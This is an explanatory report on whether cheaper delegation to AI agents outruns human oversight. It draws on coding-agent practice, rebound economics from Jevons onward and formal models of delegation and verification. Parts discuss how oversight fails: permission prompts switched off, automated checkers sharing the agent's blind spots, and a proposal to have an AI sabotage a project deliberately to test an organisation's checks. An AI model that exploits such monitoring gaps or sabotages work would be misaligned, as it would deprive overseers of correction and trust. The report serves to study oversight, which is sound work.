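# Does cheaper delegation to AI lead people to delegate more than they can oversee?

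## What the question means and how it can be measured

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, calling other software and sending messages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses roughly this definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but acknowledges that the field has not agreed on one. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and leaves the work to the person, an agent does the work, often over many steps, and reports back. A person can sometimes hand it a task in a sentence or two and do something else while it works, but checking the result still takes human attention. Researchers disagree about whether this ease of delegation leads people to hand over more work, or more consequential work, than they can check.

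Software developers met the problem early. Simon Willison, a programmer, had heard from engineers who ran several coding agents at once, but he doubted this was useful. AI-written code has to be reviewed, and he could barely keep up with one agent. Within weeks he was running several himself. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, describes having several terminal windows open, with different agents working in different folders. He could still review and merge only one significant change at a time, but alongside it he gave agents side jobs, such as testing whether some software libraries work together or clearing a warning from a test suite.

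How much an agent does unattended depends on its permission settings. A permission prompt is a request for the person's approval before the agent takes an action. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the prompt shows the planned action and then the user's options, according to Anthropic's documentation. By default, every file write and system command triggers a prompt, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this prevents people from starting a large task and walking away. An auto-approve setting removes the prompts. Willison used this setting for some jobs where he was confident that no malicious instructions could reach the agents. He sent riskier jobs to agents on remote machines, where the worst outcome was a leak of source code that was mostly public already.

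A later checkpoint is the pull request, a proposed change to a software project. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that colleagues can use it to catch bugs before the change reaches the main version.

Others have gone much further than Willison. In Mergify's *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, an engineer who had limited himself to two agents describes running as many as a dozen about eleven weeks later. He found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told a conference in June 2026 that he had been managing a few hundred agents that morning and that on some days he manages tens of thousands. He explained that another copy of Claude now does the prompting (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code*). Both men work for companies that sell tools for this way of working, so their accounts are better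 evidence of what is possible than of what is usual.

### Delegation, its cost and its stakes

Delegation means giving an AI system a task to carry out, including choices about how to do it, instead of doing the task oneself. Users may hand over these choices without intending to. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, point out that people give agents short, loose instructions, so the agent has to interpret the request, plan the work, choose its actions and decide what to report. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define "intelligent delegation" more narrowly, requiring that it also transfer authority and responsibility and make clear who is accountable for the outcome. Under the broader definition used here, a developer who types a one-line instruction and switches to another window has delegated, even without those arrangements.

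Delegation cost is everything a person gives up to hand a task over: money, the effort of explaining, waiting and interruptions. Friction is the non-monetary part. Tomašev and colleagues include verification in what they call delegation overhead, which makes sense for someone deciding whether to hand over a task. But if this report counted checking as a cost, "cheaper delegation" could simply mean "less checking", and the claim that cheaper delegation leads to less checking would be true by definition. Permission prompts raise the same problem. They are both friction and oversight, so a user who switches them off makes delegation cheaper and also removes a check.

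Delegation can grow in volume, variety or stakes. Reviewing more tasks of the same kind, such as ten cleared warnings instead of two, takes more time but no new knowledge. New kinds of task are harder to review because the person may not know the field. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the example of an experienced developer who has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language. Stakes can rise while the number of tasks stays flat, as when an agent that used to build prototypes starts editing a live payment system, so counting tasks alone is not enough to measure growth in delegation.

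Stakes are the harm an undetected error would do, including whether anyone can undo it and whom it affects. Tomašev and colleagues separate criticality, the severity of a failure, from reversibility. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one. They list verifiability as a further property, since a mathematical proof can be easy to check and open-ended research hard to check, whatever the stakes. Stakes also depend on where the agent works. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether an action needs approval, from sandboxes and other isolated environments, which determine what the action can affect once it runs. Willison lowered the stakes of his riskier jobs by running them on remote machines, without adding any checks.

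### Oversight, capacity and coverage

Oversight is checking delegated work before, during or after it is done, with the ability to stop or correct it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which is about AI systems doing AI research, requires that the overseer both understand the process and exercise informed control over it. Oversight capacity is how much delegated work a person or organisation can check well with the time, attention, knowledge and tools available.

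Chan and colleagues stress that the capacity to oversee work differs from the oversight actually done. A company with plenty of skilled reviewers may skip review to save money or out of negligence. Unchecked work is therefore evidence that people have delegated more than they *can* oversee only if nobody could have checked it, and a record of what went unchecked is not enough alone to establish that.

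Coverage is the share of delegated work that receives a check able to catch a serious error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) distinguish perceived oversight (feeling vigilant), behavioural oversight (visible activity such as running tests) and effective oversight (evaluation that could reveal the problem). Suppose an agent writes billing code that gets the tax wrong for one country, and the tests don't include that country. A reviewer who runs the tests, sees them pass and merges the change has exercised behavioural oversight, but this check could not have found the error, so the change counts as uncovered for that error. An automated test for the missing country would count as coverage, because the checker need not be human.

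Some invented numbers show why coverage has to stay separate from the amount of checking. A developer delegates 10 tasks a day and checks 8 of them properly. Agents get cheaper, and now she delegates 40 and checks 16. She does twice as much checking as before, yet coverage has dropped from 80% to 40% and the unchecked pile has grown from 2 tasks to 24. Whether she should worry depends on what is in the pile. The expected harm from undetected errors is

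H = Σ pᵢ (1 − cᵢ) sᵢ

where, for each task i, pᵢ is the probability of a serious error, cᵢ the probability that a check catches it, and sᵢ the stakes. If the 24 tasks are throwaway prototypes, sᵢ is close to zero and H barely moves. If the agent has become much more reliable, pᵢ has fallen and H may fall too, even with coverage cut in half.

### Too little time, or too little knowledge

Oversight can fail because the reviewer runs out of time or attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation, in which agents act faster than people can review and repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until people approve by reflex. Automation complacency, a related and older idea, means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term span of control from management research, where it means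 the number of workers one manager can handle. For agents, it means the number an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of allocating attention, which involves deciding which agents deserve scrutiny and when an agent must stop and ask.

Oversight can also fail because the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge the work, and more time does not fix that. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), citing Zhu and colleagues, says that human oversight scales worst where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. A lack of knowledge is also harder to see from outside than a lack of time. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how their staff use agents in research, including productivity and the interventions that tasks required. *Comprehension Audits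 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that none of these figures measures whether the staff understand the work.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill they need to judge it. A team that reviews superficially because it lacks time may therefore eventually lack the knowledge to review more thoroughly.

### Why fewer approvals need not mean less oversight

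People can check delegated work at several moments. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, sort the oversight work of software developers into four forms:

- *A priori control* means setting limits before handing over a task, such as a list of things the agent may never delete.
- *Co-planning* means working out the approach with the agent and splitting the job into pieces small enough to test.
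- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent work and stopping it when it goes wrong.
- *Post hoc review* means reading, testing and correcting the finished output.

The number of actions a person approves is a poor measure of oversight. A developer might write a detailed specification, forbid deletions, let the agent run without permission prompts, and then read every changed line. She has approved no individual actions, but she has overseen the work more closely than a developer who clicks "yes" two hundred times while watching a video and then merges the result without checking it. Anthropic similarly argues that effective oversight requires being in a position to intervene when it matters, and that approving every action is unnecessary.

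That is true but incomplete, because a person can only intervene after noticing that something is wrong, and checking at one stage cannot always replace checking at another. Reviewing an email after an agent has sent it is too late to stop it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same worry about rollbacks, which may be impossible after an irreversible action. Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. Still, checking early can reduce the work of checking later. Willison finds code much less work to review when he wrote the specification himself, because he already knows what the code is for.

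### The claim as a chain

For cheaper delegation to outrun oversight, three things have to be true:

- **Growth:** when delegation gets cheaper, people delegate more tasks, or tasks with higher stakes.
- **Checking:** the amount of effective checking does not grow in step.
- **Coverage:** coverage falls where errors matter.

The claim that delegation grows is wrong if people delegate no more tasks, and no higher-stakes ones, after delegating becomes cheaper or easier. Economists would ask about the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by one per cent, and about the rebound effect, which is the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper to use. Rising use alone is weak evidence, because models have also been getting better and people may be delegating more for that reason. A clean test would keep the model the same and change only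 the price or effort of delegating, for instance by removing permission prompts for some users and not for others. To measure stakes, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking which actions an organisation lets AI systems take without human approval, and surveying staff on the part AI plays in high-stakes decisions.

The checking claim fails if effective checking rises in proportion to delegated work. This could happen. Chan and colleagues note that agents might free researchers from routine coding, leaving them more time for oversight, and that agents leave extensive logs to inspect. They propose software that records how researchers divide their time, but hours are a crude measure because an hour with better tools may cover more work. Another of their proposals would measure checking capacity more directly, by instructing an AI system to sabotage a project in a controlled environment and counting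 how often the organisation's checks catch it.

The answer depends mostly on the coverage claim, which is also the hardest to test. The claim is false if the only work people stop checking is trivial, easily reversed or reliably correct. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record, for a sample of AI-produced outputs, what review each one received, whether it had defects, how severe they were and when they were discovered. They expect this to take companies more effort than any other oversight measure they propose. Companies can also count only the defects someone finds, so a company that stops looking for defects will record few of them. Even a real rise in defects could be due to either worse agents or less review, unless the comparison holds the level of review constant.

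### Rival views

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the fullest case that delegation outruns oversight. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which does not fall as fast because it depends on human time and experience. The danger is in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. In their account, a firm deploys agents on these tasks anyway because it keeps the gains while much of the risk falls on others, which makes skipping the check rational for the firm. The argument depends heavily on this step, because otherwise firms might simply leave alone tasks that are expensive to verify.

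That is roughly what people who see review as a bottleneck expect. If someone must read every change before it is merged, extra agents only lengthen the queue, and a sensible developer stops starting them. Willison initially had doubts of this kind. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the economic version of the argument, that establishing oversight can cost enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work alone. If the bottleneck holds, backlogs should grow while accepted work stays roughly level. It no longer holds once people accept unread work. Willison found a more responsible way around it, choosing side jobs that needed little review.

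Anthropic suggests, more optimistically, that people adapt. Newcomers approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and interrupt when something needs correcting. If people do adapt this way, they can approve fewer steps and still catch the same share of serious errors. Anthropic argues that even experienced users give agents less freedom than the models could handle, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". Anthropic sells the agent in question, but the larger problem is how to measure what the models could handle. Completing long tasks in a test with no real-world consequences doesn't show that a model can safely do them unwatched on a live system.

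Machines might also take over the checking. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action for danger before it runs. The software company StrongDM goes further. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) quotes its team on a "software factory" in which agents write code and test it against written specifications and scenarios, with no human review. Chan and colleagues allow that automated overseers could become better or cheaper than human ones, and they can monitor continuously, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable to require of people. People could then do much less checking without reducing coverage.

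Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence, because the checker and the worker share blind spots. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor. How much this matters depends on how far their errors overlap. If an agent makes a serious error in 2% of tasks and a checker misses a random tenth of those errors, 0.2% of tasks will get through with a serious error. If the checker instead misses exactly the errors the agent tends to make, nearly the full 2% will get through, and the records will list them all as checked.

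## Rebound economics: what happens when a task gets cheaper to hand over

Making delegation cheaper can push it beyond what people can oversee only if they respond by delegating more. Economists have studied this kind of response for more than 150 years, mostly in energy use, and the classic version of the argument is about coal.

### Jevons on coal

In *The Coal Question*, the economist William Stanley Jevons (1865) argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's coal consumption. Many people in Britain at the time feared that coal would run short, and a common answer was that such improvements would make it last. Jevons treated an industry's coal use as the number of works multiplied by the average amount each burns. When a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually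 the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved.

Jevons's best example was Scottish iron. Coal used per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former level, yet the industry's total coal consumption grew tenfold, so output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Thomas Savery's early steam engine was a more extreme case. It wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so it burned no coal. Some of the work people now give to AI agents may likewise have gone undone before. For example, a harmless warning in a test suite could remain for years because clearing it wasn't worth an afternoon of someone's time.

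Jevons excluded household coal, about a third of the total, from his argument because he thought most of the coal families saved would stay in the ground. The Scottish figures don't isolate the effect of efficiency. A writer whom Jevons quotes credited the improved furnaces with only part of the growth in the iron trade.

Economists returned to the question in the 1980s. Leonard Brookes, then chief economist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, argued that greater efficiency would raise energy demand across the whole economy. Daniel Khazzoom argued more narrowly that California's efficiency standards for household appliances ignored a possible rebound. According to Wikipedia's *Jevons paradox*, Harry Saunders named the claim that efficiency raises total energy use the "Khazzoom–Brookes postulate" in 1992 and showed that it holds in the standard model of economic growth under a wide range of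 assumptions. In his account, efficiency raises energy use by making energy cheaper relative to other inputs and by speeding up economic growth.

In *The Rebound Effect*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre that drew on more than 500 studies, Sorrell (2007) concluded that the postulate remained unverified. He thought it most plausible for general-purpose technologies such as steam engines and electric motors, particularly early in their spread and when producers adopt them. AI agents at work arguably meet all these conditions, so evidence from mature household technologies may understate how strongly people will respond to these agents.

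### How economists measure a rebound

The direct rebound is extra use of the thing that became cheaper, such as longer drives in a more efficient car. The indirect rebound comes from all other resulting changes, such as the driver spending the money saved on a flight. Sorrell adds the two together to get the economy-wide rebound. For delegation, a direct rebound would be a developer handing over more bug fixes because doing so became easier. If she used the time saved to have an agent write her reports, that would be an indirect rebound.

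The size of a rebound is the share of the expected saving that fails to appear:

R = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but the owner runs it a little more, which uses 1 kilowatt-hour. The actual saving is 9, so the rebound is 10%. If the rebound is above 100%, total energy use rises, which is called backfire.

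The elasticity of demand determines which of these happens. Suppose a car becomes twice as efficient, which halves the fuel cost of each kilometre, and fuel is the only cost of driving. With an elasticity of 0.5, people drive 41% more and fuel use falls by 29% instead of 50%. With an elasticity of 1, they drive twice as far and use the same amount of fuel. With an elasticity of 1.5, they drive 2.8 times as far and use 41% more fuel. In general, if efficiency improves by a factor f and the elasticity is η, total fuel use changes by a factor of f^(η − 1), so backfire requires an elasticity above 1. For small improvements, the rebound roughly equals the elasticity.

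However, drivers usually also pay for the car and its insurance, and spend their own time on the journey, so doubling fuel efficiency does not halve everything a journey requires. These other requirements make the rebound smaller, and the effort of checking delegated work can similarly limit how much more people delegate.

### What the energy studies found

Most measured direct rebounds are well short of backfire. Gillingham and colleagues selected studies with credible methods and found short-run and medium-run elasticities for driving and household electricity mostly between 0.05 and 0.4. This implies a direct rebound of 5 to 40%, with most of the studies between 5 and 25%. Sorrell put the direct rebound for heating, cooling and driving in rich countries below 30%, and expected it to shrink as people got as much warmth and travel as they wanted. He thought it might sometimes exceed 100%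 in poorer countries, where many people still lack enough heating, cooling and transport.

Estimates of economy-wide rebound are larger and much less certain. *Why ‘rebound effects’ may cut energy savings in half* (Brockway and Sorrell, 2021) describes a review of 33 studies. The 21 that simulated whole economies gave an average rebound of 58%, and the 12 that used other methods averaged 71%. Six of the 33 found a rebound of 100% or more. Many of the results were sensitive to uncertain assumptions.

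In two field studies that Gillingham and colleagues discuss, the product changed along with its running cost. In one, researchers gave households more efficient washing machines that were also larger and gentler on clothes, and the households washed only slightly more, with an elasticity of 0.06. In the other, a Mexican programme helped people replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. Electricity use fell by only 7% when people replaced a refrigerator and rose when they replaced an air conditioner, possibly because the new appliances were bigger or quieter. New AI models are likewise often both better and cheaper, so not all of the extra use is a response to price.

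### Housework, roads and email

Housework is closer to delegation than energy use is, because appliances save effort. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that washing machines and vacuum cleaners made housework in American homes less exhausting without reducing the hours housewives spent on it. Families came to expect cleaner clothes and rooms, and housewives took over work that servants, commercial laundries and other family members had done. Later time-use surveys show that American women's housework has fallen considerably since the 1960s, but many more women also took paid jobs in that period, so it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to appliances.

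Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, expects rising standards to have a similar effect in law, where clients will come to expect the thoroughness that AI makes possible. He also expects AI to create new work for lawyers, including verifying its output. One of his precedents, the cash machine, is weaker than it looks. He reports that cash machines cut the number of tellers per bank branch from about 20 to 13, that the number of urban branches grew by 43%, and that total teller employment rose. But 43% more branches with 35% fewer tellers in each comes to about 7% fewer tellers overall, which would be a very large rebound of roughly 80% but not backfire.

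Roads provide better evidence of how people respond to saving time. Chang cites Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner's finding that traffic on urban interstate highways in the United States grows almost one for one with new capacity. A wider road saves drivers waiting time rather than money, and they respond strongly to that.

Email shows how saving one person effort can create work for another. Cal Newport, who wrote *A World Without Email*, blames the ease of sending digital messages for a working day in which the average knowledge worker is interrupted every two minutes. He offers this as commentary and does not test it against other explanations. The mechanism is plausible, though, because sending a message came to take almost no effort while reading one still took time, and the sender had little reason to consider the reader's time.

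### How demand for AI responds to price

The most direct estimates for language models come from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025). *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models and pay by the token, a small unit of text. Comparing prices across models is misleading because better models cost more and also attract more users, and it gave an elasticity of only 0.55. Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices, so the researchers could also compare hosts of the same model, which raised the estimate to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also allowed for lasting differences between hosts, was 1.11.

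The estimated elasticity of 1.11 is just above the threshold for backfire, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.5. The estimate also almost certainly overstates how much total demand responds, because when one host cuts its price, part of its new business comes from other hosts of the same model. OpenRouter's own software also steers some requests towards cheaper hosts, so some of the measured response may not reflect users' decisions. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results count against a Jevons effect in the short run. They don't rule one out in the long run, since firms may take years to work out where to use AI.

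Another of their findings resembles Cowan's account of housework. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price users paid per token stayed roughly constant. Users spent much of the savings on better models instead of lowering their bills.

Elasticity estimates for cloud computing, a related market, also fall on both sides of 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, 0.63 to 0.94 from a more recent study, and about 0.5 from another. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports 1.42 for AI, based on halving the price in a simulated market. That figure follows from the model's assumptions and is not evidence of how real buyers behave, although the paper presents it as confirmation of the Jevons paradox.

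All of these are responses to money, which may be the smallest part of what it takes to delegate a task. At $60 an hour, 20 minutes of a developer's time costs $20, while a million input tokens cost about $1 on average on OpenRouter in 2025. For a task that uses both, halving the token price would lower the total cost by only about 2%. Economists at a workshop described in MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* also concluded that large fixed costs drive firms' decisions about automation. Tokens are a poor measure of delegation too, since an agent may use a thousand of them on one task and several million on another. It therefore remains uncertain how strongly people respond when handing over work takes less effort, so it makes sense to try a range of elasticities.

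### A worked example

Suppose a developer needs 15 minutes to hand a task to an agent, because she has to explain the background and answer its questions, and 5 minutes to check the result. She delegates 10 tasks a day. The full price of a task, meaning the delegation cost plus her own checking, is 20 minutes. Then a better agent cuts the time for handing over to 1 minute. Checking still takes 5, so the full price falls to 6. With an elasticity of η, the number of tasks she delegates at a full price of P minutes is

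N = 10 × (20 ÷ P)^η

| | Tasks a day | Minutes spent checking | Minutes in total | Tasks a day if she stops checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 50 | 200 | – |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 18 | 91 | 110 | 45 |
| Elasticity 1 | 33 | 167 | 200 | 200 |
| Elasticity 1.5 | 61 | 304 | 365 | 894 |

Checking time rises in every row, even at an elasticity of 0.5, where her total time falls by almost half. Total coal use rises only if the elasticity is above 1, because each ton of iron needs less coal than before. But each delegated task needs as much checking as before, so any increase in the number of tasks adds to checking time. Even if demand for AI is too weak for a Jevons paradox, people may still be unable to keep up with the checking.

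Whether she can check everything she delegates depends on how much time she has for it. If she can spare two hours a day, she can check 24 tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5 she delegates 18 and has time left over. At an elasticity of 1 she would like to delegate 33, so she has to stop at 24, find another 47 minutes for checking, or leave nine tasks unchecked.

If she stops checking altogether, her total time per task falls to 1 minute, and at an elasticity of 1 she delegates 200 tasks. The figure of 894 tasks at an elasticity of 1.5 is unrealistic, since she would run out of useful tasks and the elasticity would not stay constant over such a large change in time per task. The difference between the columns is still real, because a check she cannot skip keeps the total at 5 minutes or more per task. Even if handing over took no time, she would delegate only 40 tasks at an elasticity of 1. Without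 the check, each further halving of the handover time doubles the number of tasks at that elasticity.

A permission prompt that users can turn off provides no such floor. A rule that someone must approve every change provides little more if the reviewer spends ten seconds on each change instead of five minutes, because delegating then takes almost as little effort as it would without the rule.

The floor also limits delegation less when someone else does the checking. Suppose a colleague has to review everything the developer delegates. The time she spends on each task then falls from 15 minutes to 1, and at an elasticity of 1 she delegates 150 tasks a day. Her colleague's daily checking rises from 50 minutes to 12.5 hours. As with email, the sender decides how much to send, but someone else spends the time reading it. If she has to wait for approval, the queue will eventually slow her down,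 but until then compulsory review does little to discourage her from delegating.

### Safer tools and higher stakes

The worked example treats all tasks as equally important. The stakes of delegated tasks may also rise through what economists call risk compensation, in which people who feel better protected take more risks. In the best-known argument for it, Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that the car safety rules the United States introduced in the 1960s had not reduced road deaths overall, because drivers who felt safer drove less carefully. In his analysis, more accidents and pedestrian deaths offset the lives the rules saved inside cars.

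Later evidence is mixed. In a Munich trial, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as those without, and their drivers took corners more sharply. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat-belt laws across American states and found that belts saved lives, with no significant increase in deaths among people outside the car. The results may differ because drivers feel better brakes at every corner but notice no benefit from a seat belt until a crash. If so, some risk compensation is common, but it doesn't usually produce the complete offset Peltzman described.

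Reliable AI agents seem more like the brakes, since their users see them succeed every day. Suppose an agent's rate of serious errors falls from 2% to 0.5%, and its user responds by moving it from work where an unnoticed error costs $1,000 to work where one costs $10,000. Without checks, the expected harm per task rises from $20 to $50, even though the agent makes fewer serious errors. Willison's use of remote machines was a more careful version of the same response, because the protection that let him accept riskier jobs also limited the damage an error could do.

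Taking more risk can be reasonable. In their work on energy, Gillingham and colleagues argue that people who use more of something because it became cheaper are usually better off, and that society loses only if the harm to others exceeds their gain. A developer who lets an agent work unsupervised on her own website can weigh the time saved against the risk of breaking it. There is more reason to worry when the people an error would harm have no say in how much anyone checks, just as Peltzman's pedestrians had no say in how carefully people drove.

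### Where checking differs from coal

The closest equivalent of checking in Jevons's iron industry is ore. The new furnaces needed less coal per ton of iron, much as better agents need less explanation per task. They presumably needed about as much ore per ton as before, so ore consumption would have grown roughly as fast as iron output, which rose more than thirtyfold. If checking behaved like ore, easier delegation would always increase the demand for checking, and a shortage of checkers would limit the growth of delegation.

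But a developer can accept work without checking it. This possibility does not arise in most rebound studies, because ironmaking requires ore and a car requires fuel. Total checking time is the number of tasks, multiplied by the share that someone checks, multiplied by the minutes each check takes. People can reduce the share or the minutes whenever they like, and the output may look the same for months. How much they check depends on what they expect to find and who bears the consequences of what they miss.

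As a middle course, the developer can check a random fifth of her tasks. Checking then takes an average of 1 minute per delegated task, which brings her total time per task to 2 minutes. At an elasticity of 1, she delegates 100 tasks a day and checks 20 of them, which takes 100 minutes. She spends twice as long on checking as she did before she had the better agent, yet 80 tasks a day go unchecked. This may be reasonable for small, reversible jobs, where she can use the sample to see whether the agent's work is getting worse. Sampling is a poor way to prevent a single disastrous error, which has an 80% chance of falling outside the sample.

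Carbon pricing can also limit rebounds because, as Sorrell points out, it can hold the cost of heating or driving roughly constant while efficiency improves. The developer could do the equivalent by spending all 14 minutes saved on more thorough checking. She would still delegate 10 tasks a day, and she would check each one for 19 minutes. Few people would choose this for routine work, but it might be sensible for the tasks with the highest stakes.

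Automated checking also removes the floor. If software checks every task and takes none of the developer's time, each task takes her 1 minute, and at an elasticity of 1 she delegates 200 tasks. That is as many as if she had stopped checking, but now the software can catch some errors. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) suggests that checking may have its own rebound, with organisations running far more evaluations once each costs almost nothing, unless integrating them and reviewing their results still accounts for most of the cost. The rebound could also be partial, with routine evaluations becoming abundant while those that depend on context or involve high stakes remain scarce. Coverage could then rise on average but fall for the tasks where an error would do the most harm.

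## Formal models of delegating when checking is costly

A developer who can accept an agent's work without reading it has to decide how much of it is worth the time to read. Two papers from early 2026 treat this decision as a rational choice. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models one worker inside an institution such as a hospital or a law firm, while Catalini and colleagues model a whole economy. In both models, people may leave AI work unchecked even when they judge the AI accurately, because someone else bears much of the loss when it fails.

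### One worker and one task

Huang and colleagues give the worker two choices: d, the probability of handing the task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking the result, from 0 to 1. A worker who finds an error discards the AI's output and does the task by hand. The task can therefore succeed because the worker did it correctly, because the AI did, or because the worker caught the AI's error and then got it right. The total probability of success is

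p = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

where p_w and p_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and φ(s) is the chance that checking catches an AI error. The expected cost is

cost = (1 − d)C_w + d[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)φ(s)C_w]

C_w is the effort of doing the task by hand, C_a is the cost of using the AI (the delegation cost), and C_v(s) is the cost of checking. The last term is the effort of redoing tasks after finding an error.

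Checking has diminishing returns because a quick look finds the obvious mistakes, while finding deeper ones may require recalculating everything or asking a specialist. In the model's numerical example, a worker catches a share φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors, where s is checking effort as a fraction of the maximum and α measures how good the worker is at checking. A worker with an α of 1 catches half of the errors with half of the maximum effort and two thirds with maximum effort.

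The worker gains b_W from a success, loses ℓ_W from a failure and bears the whole cost. The institution has its own benefit and loss, b_I and ℓ_I, and counts only a fraction ξ of the worker's effort:

U_W = b_W·p − ℓ_W(1 − p) − cost

U_I = b_I·p − ℓ_I(1 − p) − ξ·cost

Turning a failure into a success is worth the benefit plus the avoided loss. By default, this sum is 14 for the worker (8 + 6) and 26 for the institution (14 + 12). The default ξ is 0.3. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Huang and colleagues picked these values to make the effects easy to see, so the sizes of the results below are not estimates for real workplaces.

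### When unchecked delegation pays

A worker who needs 2 units of effort to do the task by hand gets a payoff of 14 × 0.75 − 6 − 2 = 2.5 from doing so. If she delegates it to the AI without checking the result, she gets 14 × 0.65 − 6 − C_a = 3.1 − C_a, where C_a is the cost of using the AI. She therefore does better by delegating without checking than by doing the task herself when C_a is below 0.6.

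If using the AI costs nothing, the worker gains 0.6. The institution's utility falls from 26 × 0.75 − 12 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.9 to 26 × 0.65 − 12 = 4.9, a loss of 2.0. They disagree because they weigh effort against success differently. The AI saves 2 units of effort but lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points. For that saving, the worker would accept a fall of up to 14 points (2 ÷ 14), but the institution would accept only about 2 (0.6 ÷ 26).

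She could also delegate and check. Each error she catches is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2 = 8.5 to her, and the AI makes an error in 35% of tasks. The first bit of checking therefore gains her 0.35 × 8.5 × 2α, or about 6α, per unit of effort. If α is below about 0.17, she gains less than she puts in, so she doesn't check at all.

Her utility changes in proportion to d, so she never has a reason to delegate only some of her tasks. When using the AI costs 0.61, she does everything by hand. At 0.59, she delegates everything, and her success rate drops from 75% to 65%. She knows the AI's error rate and calculates correctly, so the result doesn't depend on overconfidence, laziness or habit.

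A whole office might still change gradually. With these values, a weak checker starts delegating when the cost of using the AI falls to 1.4 below the effort of manual work, so slow workers switch before fast ones. Huang and colleagues also show that some workers will delegate only part of their work if costs rise steeply with the share delegated.

In this model, a cheaper AI leads more people to delegate, but it gives those who already delegate no reason to check less, because the cost of using the AI does not affect whether checking is worthwhile. Cheaper delegation therefore adds unchecked work only through tasks that people used to do by hand. A more reliable AI makes checking less worthwhile for everyone, because there are fewer errors to catch.

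### Who improves, and when better AI does harm

The table applies the formulas to workers who all need 2 units of effort to do the work manually but differ in how well they check. Using the AI costs nothing, and each worker chooses the amount of checking that is best for her.

| Checking ability (α) | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Success rate | Worker's gain | Institution's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
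| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 0.6 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 25% | 72% | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 42% | 76% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 59% | 80% | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Every worker gains from having the AI, but the institution gains only from workers with an α above about 0.38. The worker with an α of 0.3 checks quite hard and still leaves the institution worse off, so the fact that workers do some checking doesn't prove that the institution benefits from delegation.

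Access to AI can also reverse the ranking of workers. Suppose the institution requires a utility of at least 6.4 from each worker. A worker who needs 4 units of effort for manual work provides only 6.3, but if she is an excellent checker (α = 1), she provides about 8.1 with AI. The faster worker who checks badly drops from 6.9 to 4.9 and no longer meets the requirement.

A better AI can make the institution worse off. For example, a worker who checks poorly but needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand prefers manual work when the AI succeeds 65% of the time, because manual work is worth 3.5 to her and delegating is worth 3.1. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating is worth 3.8 to her, so she switches, and the institution's utility falls from 7.2 to 6.2. The harm occurs only when the AI is good enough for the worker to gain from delegating but not yet good enough for the institution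 to gain. In this example, it disappears once the AI succeeds about 74% of the time. Even improving a worker's checking skill can do slight harm if it makes her just confident enough to stop working by hand.

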